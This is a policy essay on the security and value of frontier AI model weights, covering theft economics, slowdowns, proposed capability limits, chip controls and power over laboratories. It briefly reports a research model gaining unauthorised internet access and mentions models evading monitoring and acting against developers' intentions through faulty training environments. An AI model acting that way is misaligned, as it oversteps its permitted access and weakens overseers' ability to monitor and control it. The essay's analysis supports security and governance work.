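Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that weights need the strongest protection once AI makes research ten times as fast. He would want security with an 80–90% chance of stopping even a top-priority Chinese operation from stealing the weights within two years. He thinks algorithmic secrets would need the same protection soon afterwards. In 2024, before models could do much research, Aschenbrenner recommended protecting algorithmic secrets first and weights later.

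Greenblatt notes that "ten times as fast" could describe progress in AI software or only researchers' labour. In the second case, protection against the most capable states may not be the highest priority if other inputs, such as compute, mostly limit progress. Greenblatt would still want that protection, because a tenfold increase in labour would be such a large change.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three estimates of how labour affects progress, which show how much this condition matters. Each gives how many times faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. The last column extends each estimate to a tenfold speed-up, assuming a constant exponent.

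| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress with tenfold labour |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 5 times | 2.7 times |
| AI Futures Project, which publishes AI 2027 | About 8 times | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt interprets it | About 40 times | 1.5 times |

On all three estimates, ten times the labour produces far less than ten times the progress. A thief who gained only labour would have a substantial advantage but would not suddenly leave every other developer behind. Anthropic's estimate now looks too cautious, because the company's overall progress has nearly doubled since then by METR's measure, and its researchers are unlikely to be working 40 times as fast already.

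A former security professional raised a practical objection to Greenblatt's advice, replying that no realistic measures could protect a file in constant use against such an attack for two years. They thought developers would reject the isolation required because it would practically shut them down, so it would be better to prepare for the aftermath of a theft. If that is right, the value of the weights to a thief matters even more, since nobody can count on keeping them secret.

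### A leader that keeps moving

The opposing case rests on the fact that the leader keeps using its model after the theft. If the model speeds up research, the leader replaces it sooner, and the stolen copy falls behind faster than a copy of an ordinary model would. The table shows how far behind a thief would be after six months, in months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that the thief has a fifth of the leader's compute.

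| Leader's pace | Thief that only runs the copy | Thief that does its own research at 45% of the leader's speed |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 6 months | 3.3 months |
| Twice the old pace | 12 months | 6.6 months |
| Ten times the old pace | 60 months | 33 months |

Delays also matter more. If a thief needs a month to get the model running while the leader progresses at ten times the old pace, the copy is ten months of ordinary progress behind before it does any work.

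The 45% is optimistic because it assumes that both sides continue to have equally good models. Once the leader finishes a better model, it also has better researchers. Whether its lead then keeps growing depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which Chan and colleagues describe with a number called the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research keeps accelerating, so a developer with a better model pulls further ahead even of a rival with equal compute. If *r* is below 1, the leader hits diminishing returns first and the follower can gain ground.

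Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates for *r* of 1.2 to 1.9, with large uncertainty. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Dean also expects a lead in automated research to compound. But other limits could slow the leader and give a thief time. A large training run can take three months or more, and faster researchers don't make the chips run faster.

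The thief compares much better with developers other than the leader. If the leader does research at ten times the pace that leading companies managed before AI took over the work, a thief at 45% of the leader's speed works at 4.5 times that earlier pace, faster than any developer that still depends on human researchers. A thief with only a hundredth of the leader's compute would work at 10% of the leader's speed, which is about the earlier pace.

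## How a slowdown in AI progress would lengthen the value of one model

A model's weights lose value because other people build equal or better models, not because the file wears out, so slower progress would keep them valuable for longer. A stolen copy falls behind sooner when the leader's research speeds up, and would take longer to fall behind if that research slowed.

If the cost of replacing a model falls fourfold a year, the rate Ord used, it halves every six months. If it fell only 1.5-fold a year, halving would take about 20 months. The table also includes a rate twice as fast as Ord's.

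| Yearly fall in replacement cost | Cost halves every | Cost of matching a $1 billion model after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 3 months | $63 million | $4 million |
| 4-fold | 6 months | $250 million | $63 million |
| 2-fold | 12 months | $500 million | $250 million |
| 1.5-fold | 20 months | $670 million | $440 million |

A slowdown would also lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. In early 2026 the best of them were about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index and took about four months to close the gap, a rate of roughly 2 points a month. At half a point a month, closing the same gap would take 16 months. A thief who needed a month to set up a stolen model would then have 15 months before open-weight models matched it, instead of three.

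### Three kinds of slowdown

Those figures are for the case where all developers slow down together. A copy then stays ahead of free models for longer, and the best models also take longer to get far ahead of it.

If only the leader stops, followers still catch up after four months, and the thief's exclusive use ends then. But the stolen copy becomes obsolete only when followers surpass the leader's last model. That may take them longer than catching up did, because they will no longer have a stronger model to distil or a leader's example to show them what is possible.

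A third kind of slowdown happens when training stops producing better models while the compute for running them keeps growing. Ord's argument then applies, since a thief avoids the one-time compute for training but needs more and more compute for inference. Suppose the theft at first saves half the compute the thief would otherwise need. If the thief's use of the model grows 3.4-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing, the saving falls to 8% after two years, and having chips matters more than having the weights.

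That conclusion depends on why training stalled. If larger training runs stopped helping, followers would soon catch up, and anybody with enough chips could run a model as good as the stolen one. If a law stopped all training, followers would stay 8 points behind unless they copied the weights. The weights would keep their value as long as the law was in force, although a thief would still need chips to use them.

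The next table compares these cases and adds one in which only followers slow down. It uses round numbers for the points developers gain each month.

| Case | Leader's monthly gain | Followers' monthly gain | Followers match the copy after | Best model is 8 points above the copy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Everyone slows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 months | 16 months |
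| Only the leader stops | 0 | 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Only followers slow | 2 | 0.5 | 16 months | 4 months |
| A law stops all training | 0 | 0 | Not while the law holds | Not while the law holds |

A slowdown matters less for tasks that require a fixed level of ability, because a copy of the model can do them however good rivals' models are. Hacking is a partial exception, since a slowdown gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a better model. At their pace from May to November 2026, open-source projects would need nearly four years to clear the backlog of flaws Anthropic has reported.

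### Progress up to late 2026

No general slowdown had begun by early December 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress. Todd was more optimistic than most, but had predicted a top score of only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

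Data that OpenAI published in November suggest that progress has sped up. They measure perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ],

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is known as the pre-training loss.

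In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster period is less than a year long, and a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that abilities grew seven times as fast. But together with METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled, this result makes the top row of the first table more relevant today than the bottom one. The lag of open-weight models has not clearly shortened, so followers appear to be speeding up too.

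### Limits on compute growth

The most likely cause of an unplanned slowdown is that developers can't keep increasing their compute at the current rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that if both quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would together hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

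To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI notes that this spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and that the largest cloud companies are increasing theirs by about 70% a year. It thinks faster growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. But it doesn't expect progress to stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could train new models on the compute they had.

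In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how slower growth in compute would affect the abilities of AI agents. In their model, the length of the tasks that agents can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. If a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, task length would double about every eight months instead of every five and a half. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they calculated that agents would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the existing trend suggests.

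The seven-year estimate depends on the assumption that better software can't keep accelerating progress without more compute. That assumption looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research, so seven years is probably too long.

A shortage of compute would also probably cut into a large developer's experiments before it cut into the training runs for its released models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. A developer with more than a million H100-equivalents has ample compute for runs of that size. At the prices Denain and Wu assumed, 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Several followers could afford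 such a run, which limits how long a compute shortage could keep a copied model exclusive.

### Chip controls

American chip controls mainly slow followers, as Moonshot's expected delay suggests, while the leader still surpasses a copy of its model as quickly as before. A copy would therefore do little to help a state or criminal group compete with the leader, but it would give the group something that others at its own level lack.

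Dario Amodei wants to combine chip controls with slower AI development in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats an earlier call for the United States to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also supports three bills aimed at restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

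If both parts of the plan worked, leaders and followers would slow down together, and copied weights would stay valuable longest. So the plan depends on developers guarding their weights better than they would need to in a fast race.

### Pauses and delays at single companies

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

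These pauses were too short to change the value of anyone's weights much. At 2 points a month, eleven days of lost progress come to about 0.7 points on Epoch AI's index, which is too small a difference to detect with the index.

Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". At 2 points a month, the delay would amount to about 3 points if Anthropic had stopped improving its models during that time.

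Delaying a model's release can make its weights more valuable to a thief even when progress inside the company hasn't slowed. If a company finishes a model on time but releases it six weeks late, a thief who copies it early gains up to six more weeks in which no customer has it and defenders can't use it to prepare. Competitors also have to wait longer before they can distil it. Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

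Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the wait could grow over time. A thief would have no reason to wait. If the wait grew to two months, a thief who stole the model on its first day and took a month to set it up could start using it for research a month before Anthropic did.

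A single company cannot pause for long without losing its lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably has less than a month of lead to use for a pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. Lifland thinks that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. A long slowdown would therefore probably require an agreement between the two countries.

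### Proposals for an agreed limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles:

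- **Limits that can move.** How far AI may exceed human ability should depend on the state of safety methods and on what people themselves can do, so limits could loosen over time.
- **Proof before each step.** A developer that wants to pass a limit should first show that it has enough safeguards.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the threshold should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

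Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using pre-training loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

1. **Loss leaves out reinforcement learning.** GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
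2. **Developers could cheat cheaply.** They could change the training so that the loss looks worse although the model is just as capable.
3. **Developers would rely more on reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another point from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

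Under a limit on pre-training alone, the best permitted base model would stay the best for as long as the limit held, while developers kept improving finished models by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have about the same loss but differ by 22 points. A copied base model would therefore remain a good starting point, but a copied finished model, though useful at once, would soon be overtaken. A limit on finished models would remove that difference between copied base and finished models.

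### What a limit would do to the value of weights

A limit on capability stops the best permitted models from improving, but it doesn't by itself stop training methods and chips from improving. The cost of training a model at the limit therefore keeps falling, and more developers can afford it each year. A copy of such a model would still match the best permitted models for as long as the limit held, but it would become less exclusive. To keep it exclusive, governments or companies would also have to slow research or keep chips from those who want to catch up.

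A limit would affect some actors' motive for theft more than others'. Developers already at the limit would gain little from stealing one another's models, since their own would be about as good. A developer below the limit could use a stolen copy to avoid months of work, as it can today. The motive would change most for a state or group that can run a model but will never train one. Today, newer models surpass a stolen one within months. Under a limit that held for five years, the thief would have one of the best permitted models for all five.

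A slowdown would also give thieves more time to steal a model while it is still valuable. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of stealing a particular model. The chance of a theft is about 8% if the model is worth stealing for four months, and about 28% if it is worth stealing for 16. To keep the risk at 8% over the longer period, the developer would have to improve security enough to cut the monthly chance to about 0.5%.

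People who want a slowdown worry at least as much about methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a perplexity limit but warns of an "overhang", progress that developers have made but are not using. Developers under a limit would still have reasons to look for better training methods. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly to where it would have been without the limit. If methods kept improving 2.8-fold a year, two years of unused improvements would have the same effect as about eight times as much compute.

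A limit would thus make weights more attractive to thieves with few chips, and methods more attractive to thieves with enough chips to train beyond the limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict progress in methods too, partly to keep the overhang small.

Companies could also slow AI progress by changing what they use their chips for. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a developer cuts the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. This is close to the third kind of slowdown, with less training and more inference. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in the simple model of research, the developer's research would slow to about 55% of its previous pace.

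The effect would wear off if the shares of compute going to research and to customers stayed fixed. A company that quadrupled its total compute every year would regain its original amount of research compute in about ten months. It could also increase its research compute quickly by switching the chips that serve customers back to research.

Checking compliance creates its own security problem. Dean and Larsen want every company to log its computing jobs, including the code and datasets behind research work, and to let an outside auditor verify the totals. They think additional measures could keep errors to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. But a record of which code and data produced which model is nearly a list of what a weights file leaves out. A spy who obtained that record and the files it refers to would learn far more about how to make a successor than they would from the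 weights.

### Plan A and cheating on an agreement

Larsen and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which published a proposal called Plan A in July. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It relies on an agreement between the United States and China.

Under one option in Plan A, developers would publish nearly all their training code and algorithms so that outside researchers could check them, but would keep their weights and some of their data secret. Plan A accepts that the published methods would reach secret projects, and relies on compute limits and guarded weights to keep those projects weak. Know-how would then no longer give anyone a lead, and chips and weights would be the main things left to control.

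By one median estimate, a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. At today's total, that is roughly 85,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Such a project would struggle to move beyond the leaders through its own research. But with a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, it could run about 77,000 agents on modern chips. Inspectors looking for large training runs might not notice, because running a model doesn't require one big connected cluster.

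The best argument against relying on an agreed limit on training new models comes from *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. Antra argues that countries gain little from weapons of mass destruction unless others know they have them, whereas AI is useful even in secret. Antra adds that the reward for breaking an agreement would be very large and that a lot of compute is already unrecorded. Antra doubts that governments could control the training of new models for more than three or four years, but the conversation includes no data for that figure.

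Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. If an agreement collapsed, developers would be free to use all the methods and chips they had accumulated. A stolen model that had kept its rank for years could then lose it within months.

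## What each view implies for who holds power

If power lies in a model's weights, a rival state, an insider or a government can gain it secretly and all at once by getting a copy, which the developer can't take back.

If power lies in training capacity, it changes hands slowly and in public. Nobody gains data centres, a chip supply or staff from a leaked file. But a government can tax data centres, inspect them, seize them or cut off their supply of chips. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American president could stop a leading developer from moving abroad without asking Congress. Export rules cover the chips, and emergency economic powers would let the president freeze the company's money and block transfers of intellectual property, including weights. A leading developer would have to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand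 that smugglers often move at a time.

On the capacity view, concentrated ownership of compute is a greater political danger than leaked weights. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and better security would not spread that power more widely.

### A faction that keeps a private copy

If a few executives or engineers secretly keep a copy of their company's newest model, remove its trained refusals and leave with it, they are in much the same position as any other thief with little hardware. They know more about training a successor, but Redwood Research thinks what people remember is probably not enough to compete with the leading American companies. They would also find it hard to sell access openly, because a very capable model with no large training run behind it would look suspicious.

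A faction that stays at the company has better options, because it could run the copy on the company's own chips and copy each new model as soon as the company finished it. At the rate NVIDIA measured for Kimi K3 on GB300s, a thousandth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run about 1,500 agents, about twenty times as many as a criminal group could run on 32 GB300s. The company might not notice such a small loss.

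In this case, then, the faction's power depends on continued access to the company's chips and new models. If colleagues discover the faction and shut it out, it keeps only a copy of the weights of a model that newer ones soon surpass. That copy alone could be enough for one quick act, such as breaking into a ministry's computers before outsiders know what the model can do.

### A government that takes over a laboratory

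A government that takes over a laboratory gets far more than a thief does, including the chips, data, code and records. But it can't seize what the staff know or force them to work hard. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, imagines how a takeover might go:

1. The government forces the company to hand over an existing model. Within three months, other closed models are better.
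2. It demands the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of its training.
3. It compels the company to remove the refusals. The staff do so, but take twice as long as usual.
4. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and the company has to reorganise their teams.
5. Investors grow wary. The company struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for seats on the board.
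6. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Two steps in this thought experiment are open to doubt. A government that had the weights could probably remove the refusals itself, since this takes little compute. The last step assumes that departing researchers can join another company with enough chips, as OpenAI's staff could have joined Microsoft in 2023. If the government took over every leading American developer at once, researchers would have few places to go, though they could still stop working.

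Staff hold the deciding power for now, but they may not keep it. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. Governments have long experience pressuring executives. But people still direct most AI research, so a government that drove researchers away today would lose much of what it wanted.

Formal seizure also faces legal obstacles in the United States. Redwood Research notes that a president needs the consent of Congress to seize private property, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would allow it have expired. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts "soft nationalization" instead, in which companies would stay in private hands. The government would first demand information and tests, then set conditions on training and releases, and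 later bring the companies into classified work. An executive order in June created a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine new models for 30 days before release.

If power lies in training capacity, soft control suits a government better than seizure, because it lets the government use each new model without driving away the people who make the next one.

### A rival state with many chips

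China, the only rival state with enough chips to compete, could use both stolen weights and stolen methods, but how much it gained from either would depend on its own training capacity. In the earlier illustration, copying a much better model closed only about a quarter of the gap in research speed, and closing the rest required more chips.

To make the most of a stolen model, China might want to pool chips now divided among competing companies. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government can already steer these companies through licensing, procurement and the allocation of compute. If the government nationalised a company and its best researchers left, the company could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. A rival state that has stolen the weights therefore runs the same risk of losing staff as a government that takes over a laboratory.

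### A small group with few chips

For a small group, AI power lies almost entirely in having the weights. Such a group has no prospect of training a frontier model, so it gains little from stolen training methods. It can run a copy of a model on a few dozen chips, and export controls aimed at large data centres won't reliably stop it from getting them. For a task whose difficulty is fixed, such as helping with a weapon, the copy stays useful however good newer models are.

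When an equally good open-weight model appears, the group loses its advantage, but the developer also loses its ability to stop others from doing the same thing. If the task is dangerous enough, a six-month delay is valuable mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare.

### Customers and allies who depend on a model's maker

Most organisations rent access to a model or run a copy that its maker supplied, and they depend on the maker for its successor.

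The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how little control a developer can have over a model after delivering it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems, or see what people ask them. It also can't update a model like ordinary software, so to improve one it has to train a new model and replace the old one. Its contract terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it had no technical means of enforcing them.

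The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's cooperation. In February, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. He threatened to exclude it from defence work or compel it to provide services under the Defense Production Act. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the next morning a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. By mid-April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos.

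Part of the dispute was about legal permission, so it doesn't show how much the Pentagon needed newer models. But the government's interest in Mythos shows that a government with a model its maker can't switch off still has a reason to stay on good terms with the maker.

Pentagon officials also feared depending on Anthropic. One memorandum warned that the company might disable or alter a model during a military operation. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, after the government stopped arguing that the company had the access to do so. In September, an appeals court upheld a designation of Anthropic under a different law, finding that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

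Customers who rent access are in a weaker position. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It restored access on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). A foreign ministry running its own copy of either model would have been technically able to keep using it for those 19 days.

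| Customer's position | Can the maker stop the current model? | What the customer needs for a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Rents access | Yes, at once | The maker's continued permission |
| Runs a copy supplied by the maker | Not if the maker has no access to the system | A new model from this maker or another |
| Runs an open-weight model | No | Another public release, or its own training capacity |

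Open-weight models reduce dependence on any single maker, but someone still has to train and publish the next one. They benefit customers mainly because several makers publish them. If one American company cuts off a customer, the customer loses at most the difference between that company's model and the best alternative. For general work, the best alternative is about three months behind, or six if the customer rules out Chinese models.

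In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) considers European fears of a deliberate American cut-off overblown, because the June order was a hasty response to a suspected security problem and the United States has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on allies. But Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and got no promise. Reiners thinks European buyers may find Chinese open-weight models hard to resist.

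Europe has some bargaining power because leading chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Before joining an American-led agreement on AI supply chains in June, the EU obtained informal assurances that it wouldn't have to copy American export controls on such equipment. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should make almost any concession to get the latest models, such as giving large American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives.

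The short lag supports Caffarra's objection for ordinary industrial work, since a factory can usually wait three months for an equivalent model. Waiting is more dangerous in computer security, where the lag is six to seven months and an attacker may already have the better model. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington decides which NATO allies may use the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

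### Whether to guard weights, insights or chips first

Aschenbrenner ranked protecting algorithmic secrets above chip export controls, while Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would concentrate on protecting weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that extreme security could destroy the lead of a company that is only a few months ahead. A security measure could halve the speed of research, or annoy researchers so much that they leave for a competitor. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on, and splitting up information would leave fewer people to notice and solve a problem.

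Brundage thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much and, like RAND in 2024, considers weights easier to guard. A developer could require several people to approve any transfer out of a data centre and limit what the centre's cables can carry, while still letting researchers use the model. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

That aim gets easier to meet as a model ages. At Ord's rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $250 million after a year, so security that takes $500 million to defeat is too weak at first but sufficient by then. The comparison works less well for a group that can't buy enough chips at any price, since it can't train a model as a cheaper alternative to stealing one.

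Brundage accepts that leaked methods matter, but notes they are useful only with computing hardware, which governments can control more easily. This makes chip controls a second line of defence against stolen know-how. The table shows what each kind of protection would do in the four cases.

| Holder | Guarding weights | Guarding insights | Controlling chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction inside a laboratory | Helps if several people must approve each transfer | Little effect, since members may already know them | Helps if others check what the chips are running |
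| Government that takes over a laboratory | Little effect once it controls the company | Protects only what staff haven't written down | Little effect within its own country |
| Rival state with many chips | Delays it by months | Could slow several generations of models, but is hard to do | Limits both research and use |
| Small group | Helps until an equally good model is free | Little effect | Little effect, because it needs so few |

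Brundage's priority makes the most sense against small groups. Chip controls probably do more against a rival state, though a developer should still protect the few secrets that will stay valuable longest. None of these measures helps much against a government with legal authority over the company. The main checks on such a government are courts, legislators and employees who can refuse to work.

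### Whether better security would encourage a race

Some people worry that securing weights would make countries and companies race harder to build powerful AI. If rivals can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short advantage and losing does less harm. *Hot Take*, a forum post, considers two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would have a commercial or military reason to pay for training one. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build sufficiently powerful AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race.

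The post also notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though states could almost certainly steal models from the leading laboratories, which is a puzzle for its own argument. Investors may have underestimated the risk, but the investment also makes sense if much of a developer's income depends on chips, customers and new models that a thief doesn't get.

If so, better security adds less to the prize for winning than the argument assumes. Suppose that a lead is worth *v* a month and lasts four months without theft. If a theft after two months ended the lead completely, preventing it would double the prize from 2*v* to 4*v*. But if the thief could run only a fifth as many agents, and the leader therefore kept four-fifths of its advantage, the prize with theft would be

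2*v* + 0.8 × 2*v* = 3.6*v*.

Preventing the theft would then increase the prize by only 11%. The incentive would be stronger if the winner could use a short lead to gain a permanent advantage.

A related argument is that the theft of weights could calm a race by giving each side accurate information about the other's models. A country that can't tell how capable its rival's best model is may assume the worst and speed up. Giving inspectors limited access to the model could supply the same information without giving away the weights, but the inspectors would need a way to confirm that they were testing the rival's best model at full strength.

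The opposing view is that an early theft can start a race. Suppose a leader has a model that can do most AI research, and could use it to build a far more capable one in 8 months at full speed. The leader would rather take 16 months and spend half its effort on safety. A rival that steals the model on the first day and works at 45% of the leader's full speed would need about 18 months. The leader would finish only two months ahead, and neither side could estimate these times precisely, so the leader would have a strong reason to cut its safety work. If the rival first had to spend a year building an equivalent model, it would need 30 months, and the leader would finish 14 months ahead.

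Weak security might therefore discourage some investment before models can do most of the research, but make a race more dangerous after that. The second effect looks more important today, because the threat of theft hasn't stopped companies from spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. *Hot Take* also leaves misuse out of its main argument and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.
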